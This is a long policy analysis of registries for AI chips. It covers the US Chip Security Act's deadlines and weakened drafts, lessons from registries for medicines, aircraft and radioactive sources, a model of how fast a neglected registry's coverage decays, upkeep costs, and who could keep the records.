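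A year is a short time for all those steps. Commerce would have 60 days to turn its report into proposed rules, then 95 days to collect comments and issue the final ones. If it gave the public 60 days to comment, it would have 35 days left to read the replies and finish the text. The requirement and the final rules would be due on the same day, so companies would have no time to prepare unless Commerce finished early.

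Some of the bill's critics think a year is far too long. Rehman, commenting on the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, complained that some of the deadlines were "longer than my AI timelines", meaning the time left before AI becomes extremely powerful. Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened them, but notes that they are maximums, so campaigners could still press Commerce to go faster once the bill is law. The text does allow that, but Commerce may not choose to go faster when it will already struggle to finish on time.

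The requirement also became weaker between March and June. The March version, as Rehman quotes it, required chips to have a reliable check "to the maximum extent practicable". In June the standard became consistency with the recommendations in Commerce's own report, so cautious recommendations would weaken the requirement. The duty to report problems became weaker too. The 2025 bill would have made licence holders tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, was with the wrong user, or had been tampered with. Under the June text, the final rules "may" include a duty to report a failed check, after a reasonable time for repairs.

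Commerce could also waive any of the requirements without a vote in Congress, though the bar would be fairly high. It would have to find that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and went against national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. It would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative case at least 30 days before the waiver.

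Some of the cuts probably make the registry faster to build. The 2025 bill would have required Commerce to study ways of checking what a chip computes and of changing how a stolen chip works. The June text drops both. It also says that nothing in the law directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or a device that stops a chip from working outside a set area, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. New hardware takes years to design and protects only new chips, while makers can send software to many chips they have already sold. But a chip with no device key will never get one under this law, so officials will have to inspect it in person or take somebody's word.

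### The dispute over feasibility

When sponsors introduced the bill in 2025, they said the technology it needed already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association later objected that tracking might be infeasible, and Nvidia has never publicly contradicted the association. But in a November interview with MIT Technology Review, Representative Bill Foster recalled Nvidia's staff saying "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

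Foster has a stake in the bill and nothing in writing to support his claim. Still, less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to run its tracking software, which suggests that tracking is feasible. The association may have been thinking of its other members, since a chipmaker without Nvidia's attestation features would have more work to do.

The argument matters legally as well as politically, because both versions of the bill limit Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. A method that matured six months later would arguably not qualify for the first round of rules. If Commerce accepted the association's view of ping checks, it could choose another method the June text allows, such as periodic audits or a statement from an American company that it still controls its chips. Newsroom America describes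 ping checks as the toughest option. A registry based on the easier methods could open on time, but the accuracy of its location records would depend on the honesty of the people who fill them in.

### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

The bill's sponsors hope to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defence policy. Congress has passed that act every year for more than half a century, so a measure included in it is much more likely to become law than a standalone bill.

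Huizenga's June text was an amendment submitted to the House's version of the defence bill. In mid-July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that Beijing had condemned a move to add three export measures aimed at China to the bill. The House passed its version that month while the Senate's was stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). Negotiations continued into December.

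On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip measures for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Politico considered the endorsement significant. It may have been the last one needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include three bills in the defense bill and were waiting only for Scott's approval. Two of the bills are the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict exports of chip-making machines.

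The Chip Security Act was on its way into the defence bill but was not yet law. Negotiators expected to release the final text within days, and until they did, nobody outside the negotiations could be sure that it still contained the record clause and the exemption for American chips. The record clause had not changed by a word in thirteen months of drafting, though nearly everything around it had, which suggests that nobody important opposed it. The exemption looked safe too. Faisal describes the measure as covering chips shipped abroad and quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, as wanting a tag on "any chip that leaves the United States", and nobody in these accounts asks for a list of the chips that stay.

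Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave odds of up to 65 per cent that at least a couple of the measures would pass, in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026). The interview appeared on the same day as Scott's endorsement, so the odds may already be out of date, and the measures that pass might not include this one. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace that President Trump wants the defence money too much to veto the bill. Congress could still drop the chip measures before the bill reaches him. A year earlier, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the previous defence bill.

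### Thirty-one months against under a year

If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with its one-year deadline, and Commerce meets that deadline, the first requirement would bind exporters in December 2027, 31 months after Huizenga introduced the bill. Congress would account for 19 of those months and rule-writing for 12. The bill sets no date for the record of chips, so it could come later, or never.

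That is more than two and a half times the longest period Scher and Thiergart allow. The figures are compatible because their estimate leaves out the time it takes to decide to build a registry. A government that was frightened enough might skip most of that time. But it would then be writing rules in a hurry for an unprepared industry, and asking owners to report their chips truthfully when they had the most to lose by doing so.

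The delay matters because the industry keeps growing in the meantime. The computing power sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If that pace held for 31 months, companies would be selling about eleven times as much computing power each quarter at the end as when the bill appeared.

This arithmetic is one of the better arguments for a standby registry. It also supports a cheaper version, in which Congress passes the law and Commerce writes the rules, but nobody collects records until they are needed. *L* and *R* in the formula above would then be zero when the need arose, leaving only the software, hiring and entry. Those would take perhaps 16 months on the same assumptions, which is 21 months less, for almost no running cost. But the cheaper version gives up the head start on the records, so officials would have to reconstruct the history of who sold what to whom from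 the files of companies that may no longer exist.

### Registries that governments have already built

Three registries give some idea of how well such schedules are kept. One traces medicines, one lists data centres, and one was meant to list the people who own or control American companies.

| Registry | Law | Planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US prescription drugs | November 2013 | Electronic tracing of each package by November 2023 | Deadlines in stages from May 2025 to November 2026 |
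| EU data centres | September 2023 | First reports by 15 May 2024 | First reports due 15 September 2024 |
| US company ownership | January 2021 | Rules by January 2022 | Rules in September 2022, first reports from January 2024 |

Medicines are the closest match to chips, because the United States traces them by serial number from maker to pharmacy. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 gave manufacturers four years to print a unique number on every package, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed them a fifth. By November 2023, ten years after the law, each company that handled a package was supposed to send its number electronically to the next company. Shortly before that date, the FDA gave everyone another year. It then granted exemptions until May 2025 for manufacturers, August 2025 for wholesalers, November 2025 for larger pharmacies and November 2026 for small ones,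 thirteen years after the law.

Getting thousands of companies' computers to exchange the numbers was harder than printing them, because the American system has no central database. Every company keeps its own records and has to be able to read those of the companies it trades with. If a wholesaler's file failed to arrive, a pharmacy could be left with medicine it was not supposed to sell. The FDA had good reason not to enforce a deadline that might keep drugs from patients.

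A chip registry should be quicker to build than a medicine-tracing system in several respects. Chips already have serial numbers, a handful of companies design nearly all of them, and each company would have to connect only to one central database. Officials could also be stricter, because delaying a data centre harms nobody's health. But even a central system can take years. The European Union chose central databases for tracing medicines, passed the directive in 2011 and switched the system on in February 2019. A chip's record also has to continue for years after delivery, through every repair and resale, whereas tracing a medicine ends at the pharmacy.

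Manufacturers got the shortest extensions, and small pharmacies, at the far end of the supply chain, got the longest. For chips, the equivalents of those pharmacies are small cloud companies and resellers in third countries, and chips have tended to go missing at that end of the chain.

The EU's data-centre database took much less time to set up. The Energy Efficiency Directive of September 2023 required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use and waste heat every year, starting in May 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the detailed rules two days after the first deadline and moved the deadline to September. The first reports were therefore due a year after the directive. The delay was only four months, and it came from waiting for the rules, as in the example with the formula.

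It was also badly incomplete. The Commission's first assessment found that well under half of the data centres it expected to report had done so. This was partly because member states had until October 2025 to write the directive into their own law, so many countries probably had no penalty for failing to report when the first reports were due. The directive also exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection. A list of a data centre's chips and customers is much more sensitive than a report on its electricity use, so a chip registry that opened as quickly would probably be even less complete.

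The company-ownership registry is the best guide to how the federal government handles a one-year deadline. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, required most small companies to tell the Treasury who ultimately owned them, and gave the Treasury a year to write the rules. The Treasury took 21 months, and companies did not have to start reporting until January 2024, three years after the law passed. In March 2025, after a run of lawsuits, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, which were nearly all the companies the law was meant to cover.

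If Commerce took 21 months to issue its chip rules, as the Treasury did with its own, the first requirement would bind exporters in September 2028, 40 months after the bill was introduced. The Treasury's rules covered tens of millions of companies, most of them tiny, so Commerce has an easier task, although some of the companies it would regulate are among the richest in the world.

### The people and money at BIS

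BIS, the Commerce Department office that would run the registry, had about $191 million a year from 2023 to 2025 and fewer than 600 staff. That money and staff cover licences and enforcement for every controlled American product, from machine tools to missile parts. The administration's request of $450 million for fiscal 2027 would more than double the budget.

The Chip Security Act would not supply any of this money. A defence authorisation law can give Commerce a task, but BIS gets its funds through a separate spending bill, and the June 2026 text contains no funding. The two bills often pass months apart. If the money arrived late, hiring could replace rulemaking as the slowest step in the formula. Federal agencies take around three months on average to fill a post, and a security clearance can add several more.

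The registry would need few clerks. If it held five million exported chips with one event each a year, and one event in fifty contained an error that took 15 minutes to fix, correcting the 100,000 errors would take 25,000 hours a year, or about 15 full-time staff. Experienced investigators who can tell a false lease from a real one, or question a warehouse manager in Johor, are much harder to find, and BIS would be competing for them with chipmakers that now need their own compliance staff.

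Companies could take over some of the work, through tools such as Fleet Intelligence or the regular statements that the June 2026 text would accept from American companies that control their own chips. This would save BIS time, but BIS would have to rely on information from the same companies it is checking.

### What could begin without the bill

Commerce can sometimes write a rule in less than a year. The rule that closed the cloud-rental gap took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which applies before the public has commented on it. BIS can do this because the Export Control Reform Act, its main source of authority, exempts it from the usual duty to consult before making a rule. Huizenga's June text would extend that exemption to the chip rules but largely undo it by requiring proposed rules and "robust" consultation. Congress has therefore chosen the slower route, probably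 for good reasons, since rules that nobody in the industry has seen beforehand tend to contain mistakes.

The November rule will also produce some records, because it requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Anyone who applies for a US export licence has to give the buyer, the recipient, the end user, the quantity and what the goods are for. For the data centres that apply, Commerce will therefore have much of what a registry's first entry would contain. It will learn nothing from a company that decides, honestly or not, that it needs no licence. A licence file also records only what the applicant intended when it applied, so it will not show whether the chips are moved later.

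Under the same export powers, BIS could require the transfer notices that CNAS proposed. Unlike the November rule, this requirement would cover sales that need no licence. It might also be in place sooner than the Chip Security Act's requirement, if the administration wanted it.

Registering chips inside the United States would require a different law, most likely the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to answer surveys about industries that matter to defence. BIS used it in 2024 to ask American companies where they bought older kinds of chips, and it was also the basis for the since-repealed plan to make companies report large AI clusters. The House's version of the defence bill would renew the act until 2031, according to Breaking Defense. BIS could use a survey to ask every American data-centre operator how many AI chips of each model it has at each site.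 This could cover most of the three-quarters that the Chip Security Act leaves out.

A survey is much weaker than a registry because it counts chips on a single date. A company that sells 5,000 chips the week after does not have to report the sale until the next survey. No court has had to decide whether the act would allow BIS to require continuous reporting on each chip. But a first survey could supply the opening inventory, the step that the Chip Security Act does least to help with, while Commerce was still writing the export rules.

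## How fast the records go out of date

A survey or an opening inventory is accurate on one day. After that, its coverage, the share of existing AI computing power that is correctly recorded, falls. Companies install new chips that nobody enters, and old entries become false as owners sell, move, repair and scrap their chips. If the legal duty to report ends, both problems begin at once, because makers and owners then have no reason to report anything to the registry.

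### The coverage model

Let *C*₀ be the coverage on the day upkeep stops, *T* the number of years in which the world's total AI computing power doubles, and *m* the share of records that become false in a year. After *t* years, coverage is

*C* = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*T*) × (1 − *m*)^*t*

The middle term accounts for new chips. If the total number of chips doubles while the list stays the same, the share of chips that are listed halves. The last term accounts for entries that become false.

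Here is an illustration with round numbers. A registry starts complete, the total doubles every 0.75 years, 10 per cent of records become false each year, and nobody does any upkeep for 18 months. That is two doublings, so

*C* = 1 × ¼ × 0.9^1.5 = 0.25 × 0.854 = 0.21

Coverage falls to about 21 per cent, mostly because of new chip sales. It would have been 85 per cent if no new chips had been sold, but would still have fallen to 25 per cent if every old record had stayed accurate.

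### New chips

Growth in quarterly sales of computing power has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold, according to Epoch AI. But *T* depends on the installed stock, which is every chip sold and not yet scrapped, and a stock that starts small can grow faster than sales for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. It ended the year at 20 million H100-equivalents, so it must have started at about 6.7 million, and companies must have sold about 13.3 million during the year. If they sell 2.5 times as much in 2026, the stock will reach about 53 million, or 2.7 times the 2025 total.

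Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports similar growth in an entry from November 2026, with computing capacity rising 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate *T* = ln 2 / ln 2.6, or about 0.73 years, so the illustration was close. A neglected registry would lose coverage much more slowly if the stock grew more slowly. At 1.5-fold growth a year, new chips alone would take 18 months to cut coverage to 54 per cent.

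A registry that records chips at the factory would still cover most of the chips in use for a few weeks or months after updates stopped, because it would already list the chips waiting to be installed. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install its hardware in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. Many of the chips installed after updates stopped would still be listed at a warehouse, though.

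### Failures and repairs

The best long record of what happens to individual chips comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. Min, Hong and colleagues studied more than 30,000 of its GPUs in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023). The data include each GPU's serial number, position in the machine and lifespan, so they amount to a chip registry for one building. According to *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025), the data came from inventory runs and failure logs, which suggests that software did most of the bookkeeping.

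Titan had room for 18,688 GPUs at a time. If more than 30,000 passed through it in a little under seven years, technicians must have installed at least 11,300 replacements, or about 1,700 a year. A list of Titan's GPUs that nobody updated would therefore have been about 9 per cent wrong after a year, even though the machine never moved or changed hands.

Titan was probably worse than most because many of its GPU boards had failing resistors. The laboratory replaced roughly 8,500 GPUs by early 2017, some of them before they broke. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, who worked on the machine, write that the laboratory could not replace them all because Nvidia no longer made the part. The failures also came in waves, so a registry's error rate could be low for years and then jump. Of the 19,319 older GPUs that Min and colleagues analysed, 4,220 failed in one of two main ways, and many of those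 failures came after about three and a half years.

Some of Titan's GPUs also swapped places. Min and colleagues assigned each of these to the position where it had spent most of its service. That is reasonable in a study of which parts of the room damage chips, but a registry that did the same would list the wrong location for any chip that was no longer there.

Newer chips run under heavier loads, and their owners publish figures on interruptions more often than on replacements. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs and had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Hardware caused 78 per cent of the interruptions, and faults in the GPUs' own memory and processors caused a little under a third of the total. Assuming eight GPUs to a server, that is about three such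 faults a year for every 100 GPUs.

Three per cent is probably too high for replacements at Meta, because one bad machine can stop a job several times. Meta traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven machines. Many faults also clear after a restart, without repairs or any change to the registry. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 23 per cent of failures, and a smaller study, of 256 GPUs, in which it resolved 73 per cent.

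*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites higher hardware failure rates at IBM, of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If those are shares of machines, and each month's failures hit machines at random, between a fifth and almost half of the machines would fail at least once in a year. Some of those faults would be in disks and cables, which a technician can replace without making any chip's record false. For chips that leave their server for good, 3 per cent a year seems a fair guess, with Titan's 9 per cent as a bad case.

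### Retirement and resale

Even chips that still work eventually leave their first owner. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) put the usual time from delivery to retirement at about three years, in line with the warranty. They built a cluster of 128 Nvidia V100s entirely from second-hand parts and ran language models on it for a year.

Older AI chips are cheap enough for almost anyone to buy. A V100 cost $10,000 at its launch in 2018 and about $60 in March 2026. The next model, the A100, fell from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900, based on eBay listings. A registry that used the export threshold of 4,800 would cover the A100, which is just above it at about 5,000, but not the V100, which is well below it. Registries would therefore have to track covered chips through online auctions, where buyers and sellers have little reason to fill in a government form.

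The Chip Letter, reporting an article in The Economist, says large cloud companies usually assume they will keep their chips for four to six years, while others think two to three is more realistic. The companies' figure is an accounting assumption, and assuming a longer life makes each year's profit look better.

How quickly a neglected registry goes out of date depends heavily on how long chips stay in service. With the stock growing 2.6-fold a year, about 62 per cent of the listed computing power is less than a year old on the day upkeep stops. Few chips are near retirement at that point, but most of the list later retires at around the same time. If every chip left its first owner at exactly three or five years old, the losses would be as follows.

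| Year after upkeep stops | Share of listed computing power retired, three-year service | Share retired, five-year service |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Second | 25 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Third | 65 per cent | 9 per cent |

The first large batch of H100s is reaching this age now. Figures from Epoch AI imply that Nvidia sold about 890,000 H100s in 2023 and about 2.7 million H100s and H200s in 2024. On a three-year schedule, owners would retire the 2023 chips during 2026 and the 2024 chips during 2027.

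### Changes on paper

A record can go out of date even when the chips stay where they are. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That contract changed the end user of 1.5 per cent of all AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. SpaceX's purchase of xAI changed the ultimate owner of about 3 per cent of that computing power.

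A registrar could have corrected both entries from the newspapers. Smaller deals don't make the news, and there is no good estimate of how many chips change owner, user or address in a year. *m* could well be more than 10 per cent if a wrong end user makes a record false, but it could be half that if only the owner and the building matter. A registry should probably measure the error rate of each field separately, because an inspector can still find the right hall from a record that names last year's tenant.

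### The model with current figures

Replacements might contribute 3 per cent to *m* and retirement between 1 and 10 per cent in the first year, but the contribution from sales, moves and new tenants is unknown, so *m* can't be calculated precisely. Ten per cent is a reasonable middle value, with 5 per cent as a low value and 20 per cent as a high one. The table assumes that the registry is complete at the start.

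| Time without upkeep | Slow decay: growth 2.5-fold, *m* = 5 per cent | Middle case: growth 2.6-fold, *m* = 10 per cent | Fast decay: growth threefold, *m* = 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 62 per cent | 59 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 1 year | 38 per cent | 35 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 18 months | 23 per cent | 20 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 3 years | 5 per cent | 4 per cent | 2 per cent |

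In the middle case, a complete registry loses about four-fifths of its coverage if it isn't updated for eighteen months, much as in the illustration. The early weeks matter most for Buterin's proposed pause, which would need records covering at least 90 per cent of the world's computing power. In the middle case, a complete registry would fall below that level after about five weeks, plus the time new chips wait to be installed.

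The model makes simplifications that bias its results in different directions. It keeps *m* constant, although retirement and ageing would raise it in the second and third years. It counts a scrapped chip as a loss of coverage, even though that chip no longer adds to the world's computing power, which makes the results a little too low. It also assumes that powerful chips are as likely to change hands as weak ones, which is probably wrong because small owners buy old chips.

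Coverage would fall more slowly if it were measured by the number of chips rather than by computing power, because newer chips are more powerful. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 65 per cent more chips than in the quarter before, with twice the total computing power.

### What each remedy is worth

Suppose chipmakers kept sending the registry every new chip, each data centre filed one report when it installed them, and nobody ever updated an entry after that. Coverage would not keep falling. It would settle at

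*g* / (*g* + *d*)

where *g* is the natural logarithm of yearly growth and *d* is −ln(1 − *m*), the rate at which records become false. With 2.6-fold growth and *m* at 10 per cent, that is 0.956 / (0.956 + 0.105), or 90 per cent. In a stock that grows this fast, most of the computing power is always new, and so are its records.

The opposite policy does much worse. If owners reported every sale and repair of a listed chip but nobody entered new ones, coverage would fall to 24 per cent in 18 months. So a government that can manage only one kind of upkeep should choose automatic entry at the factory, with a report on installation.

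Even 90 per cent coverage would miss some chips, mostly those that had changed hands or gone missing, which are the ones officials most want to find. Reaching 90 per cent also depends on the stock of chips growing fast. If it grew by only 20 per cent a year, coverage under the same policy would settle at 63 per cent, and transfer reports would matter much more.

Barnett recommends limits on selling chips directly to small buyers, and steering those buyers towards renting from the cloud. This would reduce *m*, because fewer owners would mean fewer resales to track. But it would also restrict who may own chips, so it does not suit a registry whose supporters say it restricts nothing.

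### Aircraft

Registry records can become inaccurate when entries never expire, as happened with the US aircraft registry. Before 2010, a registration lasted until the owner reported a sale, a scrapping or some other change, and many owners reported nothing. That year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that about a third of its 357,000 aircraft records were inaccurate.

The growth term hardly applies to aircraft, because their number changes slowly and an owner has to register a new one to fly it legally. Almost all the errors came from old entries, and they could have built up slowly. If 2 per cent of the correct records became false each year, a third of the records would be wrong after twenty years.

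Starting in October 2010, the FAA made every owner register again, in stages over about three years, and then renew every three years. Owners who did not respond lost their registration. By 2020 the registry held about 300,000 aircraft, so the FAA had presumably removed many that no longer existed or had left the country. The FAA does not seem to have published an error rate for the years after the change to compare with the original one-third.

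Renewal did not fix all of the registry's problems. In 2013 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the registry lacked important information about some 5,600 aircraft in trusts for foreign owners, such as who was behind the trust or who flew the plane. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the FAA for relying largely on owners' own word. An owner can renew on time and leave false information in the record.

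Since 2023, aircraft registrations have lasted seven years. If 2 per cent of records become false each year and are corrected only at renewal, this change raises the average share of false records from about 3 per cent to 7 per cent. Seven years would be too long for chips. With *m* at 10 per cent, an average of 29 per cent of chip records would be wrong if renewal were every seven years, 14 per cent if it were every three years, and 5 per cent if it were every year.

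The FAA also has a sanction that a chip registrar would lack. Flying an aircraft without a valid registration is illegal and fairly easy to notice, because its registration number is painted on the outside. An AI chip with an expired registration would keep working inside a closed building, so the registrar would have to rely on fines or persuade chipmakers to refuse repairs and software updates for unregistered chips.

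### Radioactive sources

Hospitals and factories use small, intensely radioactive sources to treat cancer, sterilise equipment and inspect welds. Since 2009, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has tracked the more dangerous ones in its National Source Tracking System. Anyone who makes, sends, receives or disposes of such a source must report doing so by the end of the next working day.

Every January, each holder must also check its entries in the system against the sources it actually has, correct any differences and confirm the result by the end of the month. If a holder forgets to report a sale in March, the mistake should come to light within ten months, when the seller finds a listed source that it no longer has and the buyer finds one that is not on its list.

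This is the better model for chips, since they change owners and locations far more often than most aircraft. Some radioactive sources turn over even faster. The iridium used to inspect welds loses half its radioactivity in about 74 days, so its users replace it several times a year. The tracking system also drops a source once it is too weak to matter, and a chip registry could likewise drop a model that had fallen far behind newer ones.

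Before 2009, the commission relied on a voluntary yearly survey of holders. Comparing error rates before and after the change would be the best evidence of what next-day reports and reconciliation achieve, but the commission does not appear to publish how many entries holders correct each January. The case for copying the system therefore rests on its design and more than fifteen years of operation.

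Keeping these records is also a much smaller job than keeping a chip registry would be. The system covers tens of thousands of sources, held by a little over a thousand organisations that all need a licence to have them. A holder that ignored the January deadline would risk losing its licence, but owners of AI chips in the United States don't need one.

### The cluster-reporting plan

The United States has already lost one reporting duty for AI hardware. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make companies report any very large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and total computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second in one data centre with fast internal connections, or about 50,000 H100s using 8-bit numbers and 100,000 using 16-bit numbers.

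The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Commerce was using to collect information from AI companies by the end of January 2024. In September, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports and gave the public until October to comment. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never issued the final rule.

The plan lasted less than 15 months. The revocation left the Defense Production Act in place, so Commerce could still have sent out surveys, but it was no longer under orders to do so. Any list it had made would now be nearly two years old. Under the coverage model, even a list that was perfect when made would now cover only about 14 per cent of the world's AI computing power. In practice it would cover much less, because the rule applied only to very large American clusters.

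A registry meant to last through changes of government needs a statute, because a president can cancel an executive order alone, but repealing a law takes Congress. The wording of the statute matters too, since the Corporate Transparency Act did not stop the Treasury from exempting nearly all the companies it covered. A chip statute would last better if it stated that Commerce "shall" keep the registry, fixed the dates for reports, and limited the power to grant exemptions.

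The Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, so a registry that depended on it would be at risk at each renewal. In the middle case, the registry would lose about 40 per cent of its coverage in six months if the Act lapsed.

### What upkeep would take

For a large operator, most of the work would be automatic. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and 10 per cent of their records change each year. It would send 10,000 updates, or about 27 a day, mostly for repairs that its maintenance software already logs. If one update in twenty needed 15 minutes of staff time, that would take 125 hours a year. Opening 300 servers for a yearly sample check, at 20 minutes each, would take another 100 hours. Explaining differences might bring the total to 300 hours a year, which at $100 an hour would cost about $30,000, or 30 cents a chip.

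BIS's estimate for the cluster plan was of a similar size. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to be above its thresholds and estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. The reports would have covered AI models as well as clusters, but would not have listed individual chips.

Small owners would pay more per chip. A university with 200 chips in 25 servers could check every serial number in a day, but somebody would also have to learn the rules and fill in the forms. If that paperwork took ten hours a year at the same rate, it would cost $5 a chip. This is trivial next to the price of a new H100, but it would annoy the owner of a $1,900 A100. That is one reason for the registry to stop covering old models once they no longer matter.

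The registrar would need few clerks for routine changes, and a small number of chipmakers would send files listing new chips. Most of the cost would come from following up on owners that miss the yearly reconciliation or cannot explain a discrepancy, and BIS's shortage of experienced investigators would make that follow-up harder.

### What a lapsed registry is still worth

A neglected registry loses coverage much faster than accuracy. After 18 months in the middle case, its entries would cover only about 20 per cent of the world's computing power, but about 85 per cent of those entries would still be true. Officials could still use the entries, but could not assume that a company had only the chips listed under its name.

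The names of the largest owners would stay accurate longest. The five biggest had been increasing their share, so an old list would probably still show whom to contact first. Buildings also outlast chips, so a data centre that held H100s in 2025 may well hold their successors.

A registry goes out of date mainly because new data centres are built. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months. At that rate, the largest site in the world could have almost six times the capacity of the largest one in an 18-month-old registry, and it might not be listed. By then, public maps made from satellite images and company announcements would probably cover more computing power than the registry, although they would not include serial numbers.

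Suppose a registry had been complete at the end of 2025 and nobody had updated it since. By the middle of 2027, about three-quarters of the world's computing power would be newer than the list. Officials could quickly fill much of this gap by asking chipmakers for their sales files, which would identify the first buyer of nearly all the newer computing power. The chipmakers could do little to correct old entries that had become false, which would cover about 15 per cent of the original 20 million H100-equivalents, or 2.9 million. Most of these errors would come from ordinary repairs, resales and scrapped machines, but officials would have to check the entries owner by owner to find any that did not.

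## Who keeps the records and who may read them

Officials who check old entries owner by owner need to see each company's chips, addresses, lenders and largest customers. In a standby registry, the record keeper holds this information for years before any restriction depends on it. The keeper needs the power to get false entries corrected, and owners must trust it enough to report truthfully.

### Four possible keepers

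| Keeper | Who supplies the data | Who can compel corrections | Would foreign owners trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National agency, such as BIS | Chipmakers, exporters and owners, under a legal duty | The agency, through fines and refused licences | Allies partly, Chinese owners hardly at all |
| Industry body | Member companies | The body, by expelling members, unless a law gives it more power | Somewhat, if no single government can demand the files |
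| Chipmaker | Its own sales staff and its customers' software | The maker, by withholding chips or repairs | They already depend on it, but some compete with it |
| International body | Governments, from their national lists | Member governments, since the body can only report a refusal | Probably the most |

With a statute behind it, BIS could correct American owners' entries more easily than the other three keepers could. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) also favors government keepers. It recommends that national governments run registries of advanced AI models with little outsourcing, keep them confidential and use formats that match other countries'. Developers that did not comply would be fined a share of their annual turnover, and companies using a model would have to check that it was registered. A rule like the last one would suit chips, because owners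 would correct many entries without a visit from BIS if lenders, landlords and repair depots had to refuse unregistered chips.

There is less reason to trust BIS to keep the records secret. Export-control law generally protects what companies tell the bureau from public-records requests, but the records could still be hacked. In 2006 BIS had to replace hundreds of computers after an attack through Chinese servers, and in 2023 hackers linked to China got into the Commerce Secretary's email. BIS also investigates smuggling, so an owner's honest report might be used as evidence against it. Congress could give the registry to a separate office and forbid it to share the records. Owners would then have less reason to lie, but investigators couldn't use the records they most want.

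An industry association could keep the records, as the GSMA does for mobile phones. The GSMA, which represents mobile operators, allocates phones' identifying numbers and runs an international list of stolen phones, but operators can choose not to use the list. For chips, the obvious candidate is the Semiconductor Industry Association, which has objected to the Chip Security Act's tracking provisions. A private keeper's independence also depends on the law where it stores its files. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get bank-transfer records from the American data centre of SWIFT, a Belgian co-operative. European regulators objected when newspapers revealed this in 2006, and SWIFT later arranged to store intra-European messages outside the United States.

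Chipmakers already have much of the data and can obtain more without a law. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia makes neocloud companies list their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates chips. Nvidia, which declined to comment, can reportedly also take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. This power depends on demand staying ahead of supply, and it covers only Nvidia's chips. Google and Amazon buy from Nvidia but also design competing chips, and are unlikely to want Nvidia to hold a full list of their chips.

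Nvidia also profits from the sales it would be recording, and Jensen Huang's failure to give senators a figure for Megaspeed counts against trusting the company to keep the records. Martin reports that Nvidia is under added scrutiny because of news reports about Huang. The company is creating a chief compliance officer role, which will report to both Huang and the board.

It isn't clear who would see the data from Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's tracking software. Nvidia says the customer manages the data, but its technical description says the program on each machine sends its readings to a cloud service. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said whether the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will receive any of the data outside an audit.

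An international body would be easier for foreign owners to accept. Al Ramiah and colleagues take the International Atomic Energy Agency and the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention as models for a worldwide regime that includes a chip registry. Both bodies get their declarations from governments, so each country would still need its own list. If a government refuses to correct its declaration, the nuclear agency can report it to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China, which have most of the chips, can each veto action there. The chemical treaty also took more than a decade to negotiate and then over four years to come into force.

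The most practical arrangement is probably for a national agency to receive files directly from chipmakers, in a format that would let an international body later merge them with other countries' files.

### What a leaked list would reveal

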